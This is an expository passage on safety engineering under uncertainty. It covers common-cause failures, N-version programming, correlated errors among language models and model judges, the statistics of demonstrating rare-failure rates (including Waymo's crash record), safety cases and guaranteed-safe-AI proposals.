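In the F-16 example, the figure of 5 g determined both the recovery manoeuvre and when to begin it. If the figure is too high, the aircraft needs more height than expected to recover, and the system starts the recovery too late. Any Simplex design has this weakness if its recovery region comes from the same model as its backup controller. It can suffer a common-cause failure, in which parts meant to protect each other fail for the same reason.

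In learned systems, it is easy to overlook that a safety check may share the flaws of the planner it checks. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns of this in systems where one network predicts the future and also chooses or scores actions. If that network fails to represent a pedestrian, the planner will propose driving on and the safety check will approve. A backup that uses a separate radar and a simple braking rule may be less accurate on average but is less likely to miss the same pedestrian. Corrupted measurements can also defeat a correct safety filter, because the filter then checks a state that the machine is not in.

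Backups can also go untested because the main controller is good. Haroon and colleagues trained a controller for a more complex quadrotor with 12 state variables, and the filter never acted in their tests, even with the mass 30% too high or too low, so those tests provided no evidence about the backup. In the linear model, with the chosen interval between commands, the backup makes some deviations grow by about 19% per step instead of shrinking them. When the backup flew the simulated drone by itself, the drone stayed in the air but rotated back and forth far more than under the learned controller. The paper acknowledges the missing guarantee and suggests redesigning the backup or shortening the interval. Engineers generally have to force a backup to act during testing, as Jäger's team did by reversing the steering.

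### The cost of needless interventions

Unnecessary interventions reduce performance. In the maze, the robot took 42.2 seconds without a filter, 48.7 seconds with a filter that had no margin and 54.4 seconds with the full margin, so the margin caused almost half of the delay. On the delivery vehicle, predicting 15 steps ahead kept deviations on circular paths below 0.7 metres, so the main controller could not use the outer 0.3 metres of the permitted width even when it was working properly.

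Interventions can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, so Uber's engineers had made their test car wait a second before braking. A filter near its limit may switch on and off many times a second as measurements fluctuate, which wears out motors and makes the motion jerky. Jäger and colleagues found that noise also caused false interventions when they used only a few nearby points to estimate how sharply the path ahead curves. Averaging over more points removed most of these interventions, but made the estimate too low at sudden bends, where intervention is most needed.

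A better model lets a safety filter allow more actions without reducing the protection. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes how a machine can improve its model without leaving the region it can prove safe. In the paper, an action counts as safe only if every outcome possible under the model leads to a state from which another safe action exists. A more uncertain model allows more outcomes, so fewer actions qualify. Data from the safe actions rule out some of those outcomes, so more actions qualify and the machine can collect data from a larger region.

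This works only if the first model's range of outcomes includes the true one and if nearby states behave similarly, so that data from inside the safe region help predict what happens just outside it. Even then, the expansion eventually stops. Yang and colleagues prove that their method reaches a point where no safe action would make the model more certain and no further action can be proved safe. In their simulations of classic control tasks, the method reached this point within a few rounds without violating any limits. Some of the actions still excluded may be safe, but the machine could not test them without risking an accident.

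## Redundancy and shared errors

Engineers often install two or three parts where one would do, so that the machine keeps working when one of them fails. This redundancy works well against faults that affect one part at a time, such as wear or a broken wire, but not against an error that every part contains. Errors in the nominal model are often shared in this way, because designers tend to use the same model for all the parts.

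### Independence and the beta factor

Suppose a chemical plant has two protection channels, each with its own sensor, computer and valve, and either channel can shut the plant down. Each fails to act on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same demand is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

Real channels also have common-cause failures. The same technician may have set both sensors wrongly, or a fire may destroy both cables. The beta-factor model attributes a share β of each channel's failures to such causes and treats the rest as independent. If *q* is the probability that one channel fails, then

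$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta q + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,q\bigr]^2$$

With β = 0.1, the shared part βq is one in 10,000 and the independent part is less than one in a million. The pair fails about a tenth as often as one channel, but about a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. A third channel would make the independent part negligible but would not change the shared part. Reducing β to 0.01 would cut the pair's failure probability about ninefold, so removing shared causes helps far more here than adding channels.

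The nuclear industry has led the study of these failures. Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 reactor safety study in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Estimating β is difficult because good channels rarely fail together, so engineers have few cases to count and rely partly on judgement about what the channels have in common. The model assumes that shared failures are a fixed proportion of all failures. If a better valve design halves *q*, the formula halves the shared part too, even though both valves may still be in the same basement, where one flood could disable them both.

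Extra channels also cause extra shutdowns. If each of the two channels gives one false alarm a year, the plant stops needlessly about twice a year. Designers can instead install three channels and shut the plant down only when at least two signal a fault, so that a single false alarm has no effect. If the channels fail independently, this arrangement misses about three demands in a million instead of one, because any of the three pairs can fail together.

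### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Hardware redundancy works largely because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that redundancy does not necessarily work for software, whose failures come from design mistakes. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

Copies can still help if they run in slightly different circumstances. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the software loosely in step. This arrangement tolerated 82% of the software failures, because many mistakes cause a failure only when the machine is in a particular state. Both copies will still fail when the failure depends only on the input.

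In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from one specification, and the machine uses the answer that most of them give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978. Supporters of the method assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1984 experiment, published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. These differed for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27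 programs on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Most of the programs rarely failed, and six never did. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, when about 127 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed on each of two tests.

| | Failures per million tests |
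|---|---|
| Average single program | 702 |
| Both programs of an average pair, if independent | 0.36 |
| Both programs of an average pair, as observed | 13 |

Adding a second program made complete failure about 54 times rarer on average, but it would have been nearly 2,000 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. Some pairs did much worse than the average. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of the same tests, so adding the California program as a backup would have prevented none of those failures.

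The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot the case where the angle is 180 degrees when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the common faults they had examined.

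The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the common faults. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused the critics of misdescribing it.

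### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how programmers who never communicate can produce programs that fail together. Let θ(*x*) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all the inputs that occur in use gives

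$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two systems fail independently, the probability that both fail is the square of the average failure probability. The variance in failure probability across inputs can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose one input in 100 is hard, one program in ten fails on it, and no program fails on the other 99. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and two programs fail together once in 10,000. This matches the protection channels with β = 0.1, although no single event caused both failures. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

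Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect of shared failures for an assumed population of programs with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Majority voting would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent. Voting can also raise the chance of failure on an input that most programs get wrong. If 60% of programs fail on it, a majority vote among three fails about 65% of the time, and a vote among 21 fails about 83% of the time.

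Littlewood and colleagues accept that the assumption of independent failures is untenable but still consider diversity useful. Across all possible groups of three from the 27 programs, majority voting was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer therefore can't infer from two failure rates of one in 1,000 that the pair will fail once in a million, and has to measure the pair's failure rate directly.

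Managers can also force the teams to work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages or test methods. The two development methods, A and B, then have their own difficulty functions, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance between their failure probabilities is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. This is possible in principle, but designers rarely know in advance which inputs will be hard for each method.

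Airbus had separate teams write different versions of the flight control software for the A320 and later aircraft. Boeing decided against this for the 777, although that aircraft has a simpler backup controller. Boeing objected to the cost, and also to keeping the teams apart, which would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps them find mistakes in the requirements that would otherwise end up in every version.

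### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code reports that people are experimenting again with many versions of one program. Developers also ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. This voting helps more when the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face it was 42%, compared with 13%.

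Models from the same company or with the same base architecture gave the same wrong answer more often, but choosing models that differed in both reduced this agreement only slightly. On Hugging Face, a typical pair with neither in common still gave the same answer on about 40% of the questions both got wrong. More accurate models agreed more often even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a direct connection between them.

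Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one. It samples five answers per model to each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. This separates errors that two models share because of how they work from errors that most models make on that question. Both kinds can mislead a user who relies on a majority vote.

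Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for a different problem, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Their similarity score is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where *c<sub>obs</sub>* is the observed agreement and *c<sub>exp</sub>* the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, *c<sub>exp</sub>* is 0.9² + 0.1²/3, or about 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, κ is about 0.46. The full version also takes into account how much probability each model gives to every option.

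Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar errors. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and using a different architecture did not appear to be enough to prevent it. Faulty answer keys may explain part of it, because when the key is wrong, good models that all give the true answer appear to share a mistake.

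Newer models have since surpassed those used in both 2025 studies, but a more recent test found the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right only 75% of the time but erred independently, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

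The comparison is somewhat unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best before seeing the results. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions and concludes that the group "knows" the answer. That is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers with the same job description. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not be entirely due to error, but applying to more employers helped much less than it would have if the employers' judgements were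 unrelated.

### One model checking another

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another's work. Suppose a second model checks the answers of a model that gets 10% of them wrong. If the checker misses a random tenth of the errors, 1% of all answers will be wrong and unnoticed. If the checker shares half of the first model's mistakes, at least 5% of all answers will be wrong and unnoticed. Adding more checkers that share those same mistakes won't bring the figure below 5%.

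Goel and colleagues measured this effect by having nine models judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers corrected for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

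Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Judges also underestimated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers to questions that they got wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing each judge's verdicts with known correct answers for every model it evaluates, but these answers are hard to obtain for tasks that people can't check.

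Models may still be useful as checkers despite these results. Most of the evidence comes from questions with short answers, and checking a solution can be much easier than finding it. A model that can't write a proof may still notice an invalid step, and a program can run tests on code without relying on a model's judgment. Goel and colleagues also note that they found only correlations, and that proving cause would require making one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

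### Defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection so that each can stop an accident that the earlier ones failed to prevent. A chemical plant might have a control system that keeps the pressure low, an alarm for the operator, an automatic shutdown, and a relief valve that opens mechanically. If each of the four layers failed independently on one occasion in ten, all four would fail together on one in 10,000. But if the control system, the alarm and the shutdown all rely on the same faulty pressure sensor, only the relief valve protects the plant.

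Littlewood and colleagues describe functional diversity, in which the subsystems differ as much as possible in their inputs, technology and operating principles. For example, an aircraft may have instruments that estimate its altitude in physically different ways. The table shows which shared errors different choices can reduce in a car that has to detect pedestrians.

| Difference between layers | Shared error it can reduce | Error that may remain |
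|---|---|---|
| Second camera of the same type | a broken or dirty lens | fog, darkness |
| Different training data | gaps and wrong labels in one data set | situations missing from both data sets |
| Different designers | individual slips and misunderstandings | a wrong specification, inputs that are hard for everyone |
| Different physical principle, such as radar | conditions that defeat cameras | a shared power supply or decision rule |

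Using sensors that work on different physical principles usually gives the strongest reason to expect different failures, because an engineer can explain why fog affects a camera much more than a radar. If the second component is instead a network trained on similar images, engineers have to test whether it makes different mistakes. Separate data and designers also help, but the experiments with programmers and language models show that neither makes failures independent.

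Safeguards for language models can be more alike than they look. Goel and colleagues mention unlearning, a training method intended to remove dangerous knowledge. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training a model to refuse harmful requests, but later research found that the two worked in much the same way, so a trick that defeats one may also defeat the other. A restriction on which files a program can open is more plausibly a separate layer, because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

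Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, argues that safety analysts should treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming that its failures are independent. He recommends parallel deterministic systems ("guardian angels") that take over when the risk rises, much as in the Simplex architecture. The paper doesn't test this proposal. A parallel system can also still share a sensor or a mistaken requirement with the AI.

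Developers can look for shared weaknesses by testing layers together. Suppose two filters each stop 99% of attacks in separate tests. If they fail independently, about one attack in 10,000 should get through both. If six attacks get through in a joint test of 1,000, the observed rate is 60 times higher than that. Developers can study those six attacks to look for the weakness the filters share, though there may be other shared weaknesses that the test did not cover.

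## What evidence can show about rare failures

Tests seldom catch rare failures, so engineers have to work out how much a record without failures proves. For example, if two safeguards together let through one attack in 500, there is still a 14% chance that none would get through in a test of 1,000 attacks.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p* need a test so long that a system with rate *p* would pass it only 5% of the time:

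$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A test of 1,000 attacks with no failures supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below three in 1,000. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 attacks with no failures. In general, supporting a rate below *p* takes 3/*p* attacks if there are no failures, about 4.7/*p* if there is one, and 6.3/*p* if there are two. The 95% describes the test rather than the system, so if twenty teams each test a system that fails at exactly the rate *p*, on average one of them will see no failures and declare success.

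*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects target failure rates from several industries. The table applies the rule of three to some of these rates.

| System | Target | Failure-free record for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system of the highest grade, rarely called on | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| US nuclear reactor, damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
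| Car brakes on all wheels, random hardware faults | 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion hours |

Showing with 95% confidence that a critical aircraft system meets the target of at most one failure per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. A thousand airliners flying day and night would need about 340 years to complete those hours. The target is still sensible. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system that just meets it has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

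### The record of driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the study. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

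The distance needed grows if the cars do have fatal crashes, but fewer than human drivers. If their death rate is 20% below the human rate, showing that they are safer would typically take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to measure their safety accurately until a great many are on the road.

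Ten years later, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has nearly reached the first of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. But the 275 million figure assumes no deaths, and at least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo car. *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of the car in September 2025, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's published comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Counting one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to about 580 million. The mileage therefore can't yet show that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company hasn't driven enough miles to report fatal crashes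 separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries.

The evidence on less rare crashes is much stronger.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. Waymo may have been lucky, but the 95% upper confidence bound for three events is still below eight, less than a seventh of the benchmark.

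These are the company's own comparisons, but an outside study broadly agrees with them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, examined about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human one.

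Comparisons per mile also depend on whether anyone is in the car. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, which probably makes Waymo's injury figures look better. Empty cars can't explain why Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, or why the IIHS found fewer crashes of every kind.

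Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and in November 2026 California suspended the company's driverless freeway service, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that one car had driven into a construction zone and another had tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic. These problems are compatible with a good record on city streets, which is weak evidence of safety on freeways. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, has also warned that today's data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

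### Why testing can't reach the aviation target

Car makers can count crashes that happen fairly often, but aircraft software has to meet its reliability target before any such record exists. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, uses the example of a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. If the software just meets that requirement, testers would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000.

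Extrapolating from the improvement as developers repair faults does not avoid the need for impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which six repairs reduced one program's chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%, roughly along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But each fault is harder to find than the one before it, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

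Testing time depends on the number of trials, so a system that acts rarely is easier to test. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for the first failure falls to about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli warn that this estimate is optimistic, because such systems usually need longer for each calculation and someone has to check every answer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a clean test. If testers start with no opinion about the failure rate and see *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* hours without one is

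$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without one, but only a 9% chance of doing so for the next 10,000. Testers must observe a billion failure-free hours before they can expect, with even odds, another billion.

A repair weakens the existing evidence, because it may introduce a new fault. Evidence from the old version applies to the new one only if the repair did no harm, which itself needs testing. The same problem affects Waymo's safety record. SlashGear mentions reports that the company made its driving software more aggressive, so some of its miles may reflect software that it no longer uses. A bad update could also reach thousands of cars at once, but Waymo's confidence intervals treat crashes as independent random events.

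Other evidence helps less than one might expect. If a company's development method has produced *n* products and all of them met their targets, someone who started with no opinion about the method would put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten products. Engineers can't build in a safety factor either, because software has no equivalent of load. A beam that holds 150 tonnes will hold 100, but a program that handles a large input correctly may fail on a smaller one.

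Standards bodies have largely accepted this. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, on the grounds that no available method gives trustworthy results, and relies on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

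Littlewood and Strigini prefer designs that don't need software to be more reliable than testing can show. British nuclear guidelines, for example, told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test for that failure rate, and separate protection has to provide any further reliability the plant needs.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

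Their argument assumes that testers start with no opinion, which is rarely true. Simple software that engineers have analysed thoroughly, for example, may well contain no dangerous fault. But a full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify all of those probabilities. Littlewood and several colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only the beliefs an assessor can defend. The method then assumes the most pessimistic probability distribution consistent with those beliefs.

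In the simplest version, the assessor states the probability θ that the software has no dangerous faults. The remaining 1 − θ could belong to any failure rates. If it all belongs to a single rate *x*, then after *n* clean trials the expected failure rate is

$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,x\,(1-x)^n}{\theta + (1-\theta)(1-x)^n}$$

A high failure rate *x* would almost certainly have caused a failure during the test, and a very low *x* does little harm. The worst value is close to 1/*n*, where *n* is the length of the test. The result for that value gives the test length needed to support an expected rate of one failure in a billion hours.

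| Belief before testing that there is no dangerous fault | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 280 million |
| 90% | 39 million |
| 99% | 3.7 million |

Without a prior opinion, the usual calculation requires about a billion hours of operation. Starting with a prior opinion can reduce this to 3.7 million hours, which a fleet of 1,000 aircraft could collect in little more than a year of ordinary service. That is still too long for a test before the first flight.

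The improvement comes from θ, which someone has to justify. Under the formula for development methods, justifying a θ of 99% would require 98 earlier projects of the same kind, all free of dangerous faults. If the software fails even once, the hypothesis of no faults is false and this version of the method gives no useful limit. This version also wouldn't suit the death rate of a driverless car, which can be in a fatal crash through no fault of its own. An assessor would have to defend a belief that the rate is low rather than zero.

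### Doubt about the argument itself

When testing can't reach a target, people often calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the condition that the argument is sound. The formula for the unsinkable ship applies here too. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. Then

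$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-5}$$

The total is one in 100,000, ten thousand times the reported figure, and almost none of it comes from the report's own calculation.

One chance in 1,000 is at the low end of the range suggested by a statistical study that Ord and his co-authors cite. According to the study, between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and his co-authors also divide errors into three kinds: a wrong theory, a wrong model built from a good theory, and a wrong calculation. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is an example of a wrong model. Its designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

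Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied on the Earth's survival so far, but observers will always find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is.

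Ord and colleagues argue that correcting an error could raise a near-zero risk estimate far more than lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. They also argue that a safety report could be good enough even though any argument in it might be flawed, because independent arguments reduce the doubt, as all of them would have to fail. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, includes the arguments that black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to lose their charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter.

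The formula's weak point is that nobody knows how to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument for safety does not mean that the activity is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider analysis, their upper limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The formula is therefore better for showing that a tiny estimate is not credible than for finding the right one. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that, whatever the true risk is.

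### Safety cases

If the assumptions matter more than the final figure, engineers need a way to make them explicit. One way is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence such as tests or proofs. For a driverless taxi, one claim might be that the cars rarely injure pedestrians on city streets. The crash record supports this only if next year's streets and software will resemble last year's. A good safety case states that assumption as a separate claim, which needs its own evidence.

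*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a stricter form of assurance case called Assurance 2.0. The case's author must justify each step from evidence to claim, and reviewers record their doubts, known as defeaters, in the case. Someone must then answer each doubt or weaken the claim. The aim is an argument that no realistic new information would overturn. Waymo's trouble with construction zones would be a defeater for a claim about all roads, but not for one limited to city streets.

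In aviation the safety case comes at the end of a longer process. Bloomfield and Rushby list eight steps:

1. describe the environment
2. state what the system must do
3. analyse the hazards
4. write safety requirements
5. check that those requirements deal with the hazards
6. specify how the system will work
7. verify that the finished system meets the requirements
8. assemble the safety case

They say no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. Investigators have traced every accident to the fifth step, sometimes together with earlier steps or wider organisational failures. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers had not dealt with how likely or how dangerous a fault in a single sensor would be.

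A safety case can't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of, and the people who write it usually want the system approved. Ord and his co-authors suggest having a second team argue that the danger is real. Bloomfield and Rushby see difficulties at nearly every step of making a safety case for a general-purpose AI model. The developer doesn't know where customers will use the model, which makes hazard analysis hard, and nobody understands the learned behaviour well enough to verify it.

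### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others hope to replace much of the testing of AI systems with proof. Their paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the outcomes to avoid; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a probability limit that anyone can check. The AI system itself can remain opaque, because the proof concerns the effects of its outputs.

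Let *W* be the set of worlds that the world model allows, and suppose the verifier proves that the chance of breaking the specification is at most δ in every one of them. Then

$$P(\text{specification broken}) \;\le\; \delta + P(\text{reality lies outside } W)$$

The proof makes δ small but doesn't reduce the other term. If δ is one in a billion and there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, the proof can only guarantee that the probability of failure is at most about 1%. This calculation cautiously assumes that the system fails whenever an assumption behind the proof is false, as Littlewood and Strigini recommended in 1993. In the earlier example of the robot and the wall, if the slope is steeper than the proof about the safety filter allows for, the robot passes the limit even though the proof is still correct.

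Critics argue that this problem rules out ambitious uses, since nobody can write down a trustworthy model of how, say, a population will react to a chatbot. Dalrymple and his co-authors reply that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the intended use require, and that it can represent uncertainty by allowing many possible outcomes. People can inspect and test it, which they can't yet do with the inner workings of a large network. Engineers can also add a monitor and a backup controller in case the world model stops matching reality.

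This reply is convincing for systems in surroundings that engineers model well, such as a chemical plant. There the proof covers more cases than any test could, and the remaining doubt is about a model that specialists have checked against measurements for decades. The reply is much weaker where the model would be new. If *W* allows more outcomes, it is more likely to include the real world, but the proof becomes harder to obtain, and with enough uncertainty the verifier could approve almost nothing.

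Bloomfield and Rushby welcome the proposal as an exception to the weak methods they see elsewhere, but object that it covers only three of their eight steps: the environment, the safety requirements and verification. It leaves out hazard analysis, the check that the requirements deal with the hazards, and the overall safety case, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone parts. A proof that an AI system meets its specification does not protect against a harm that the specification omits.

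## Safety margins for general-purpose AI models

Hazard analysis starts from what people will use a system for, and the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't list its uses. The largest developers therefore start from what a model can do. They pick abilities that would make severe harm possible, such as giving someone with an undergraduate science degree enough help to produce a biological weapon, and plan stronger safeguards for any model that has them. The level of ability at which those safeguards become necessary is called a capability threshold, and the safety margin is the distance between a model's test results and that threshold.

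Testing a model's capabilities is less conclusive than loading a beam until it breaks, because capability tests mostly err by underestimating what the model can do. A success shows that the model can solve the problem, unless the answer was in its training data, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time, someone who makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct result has an 89% chance of getting at least one. Testers try to bring out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation, but their result is still only a lower bound on what a more determined user could get.

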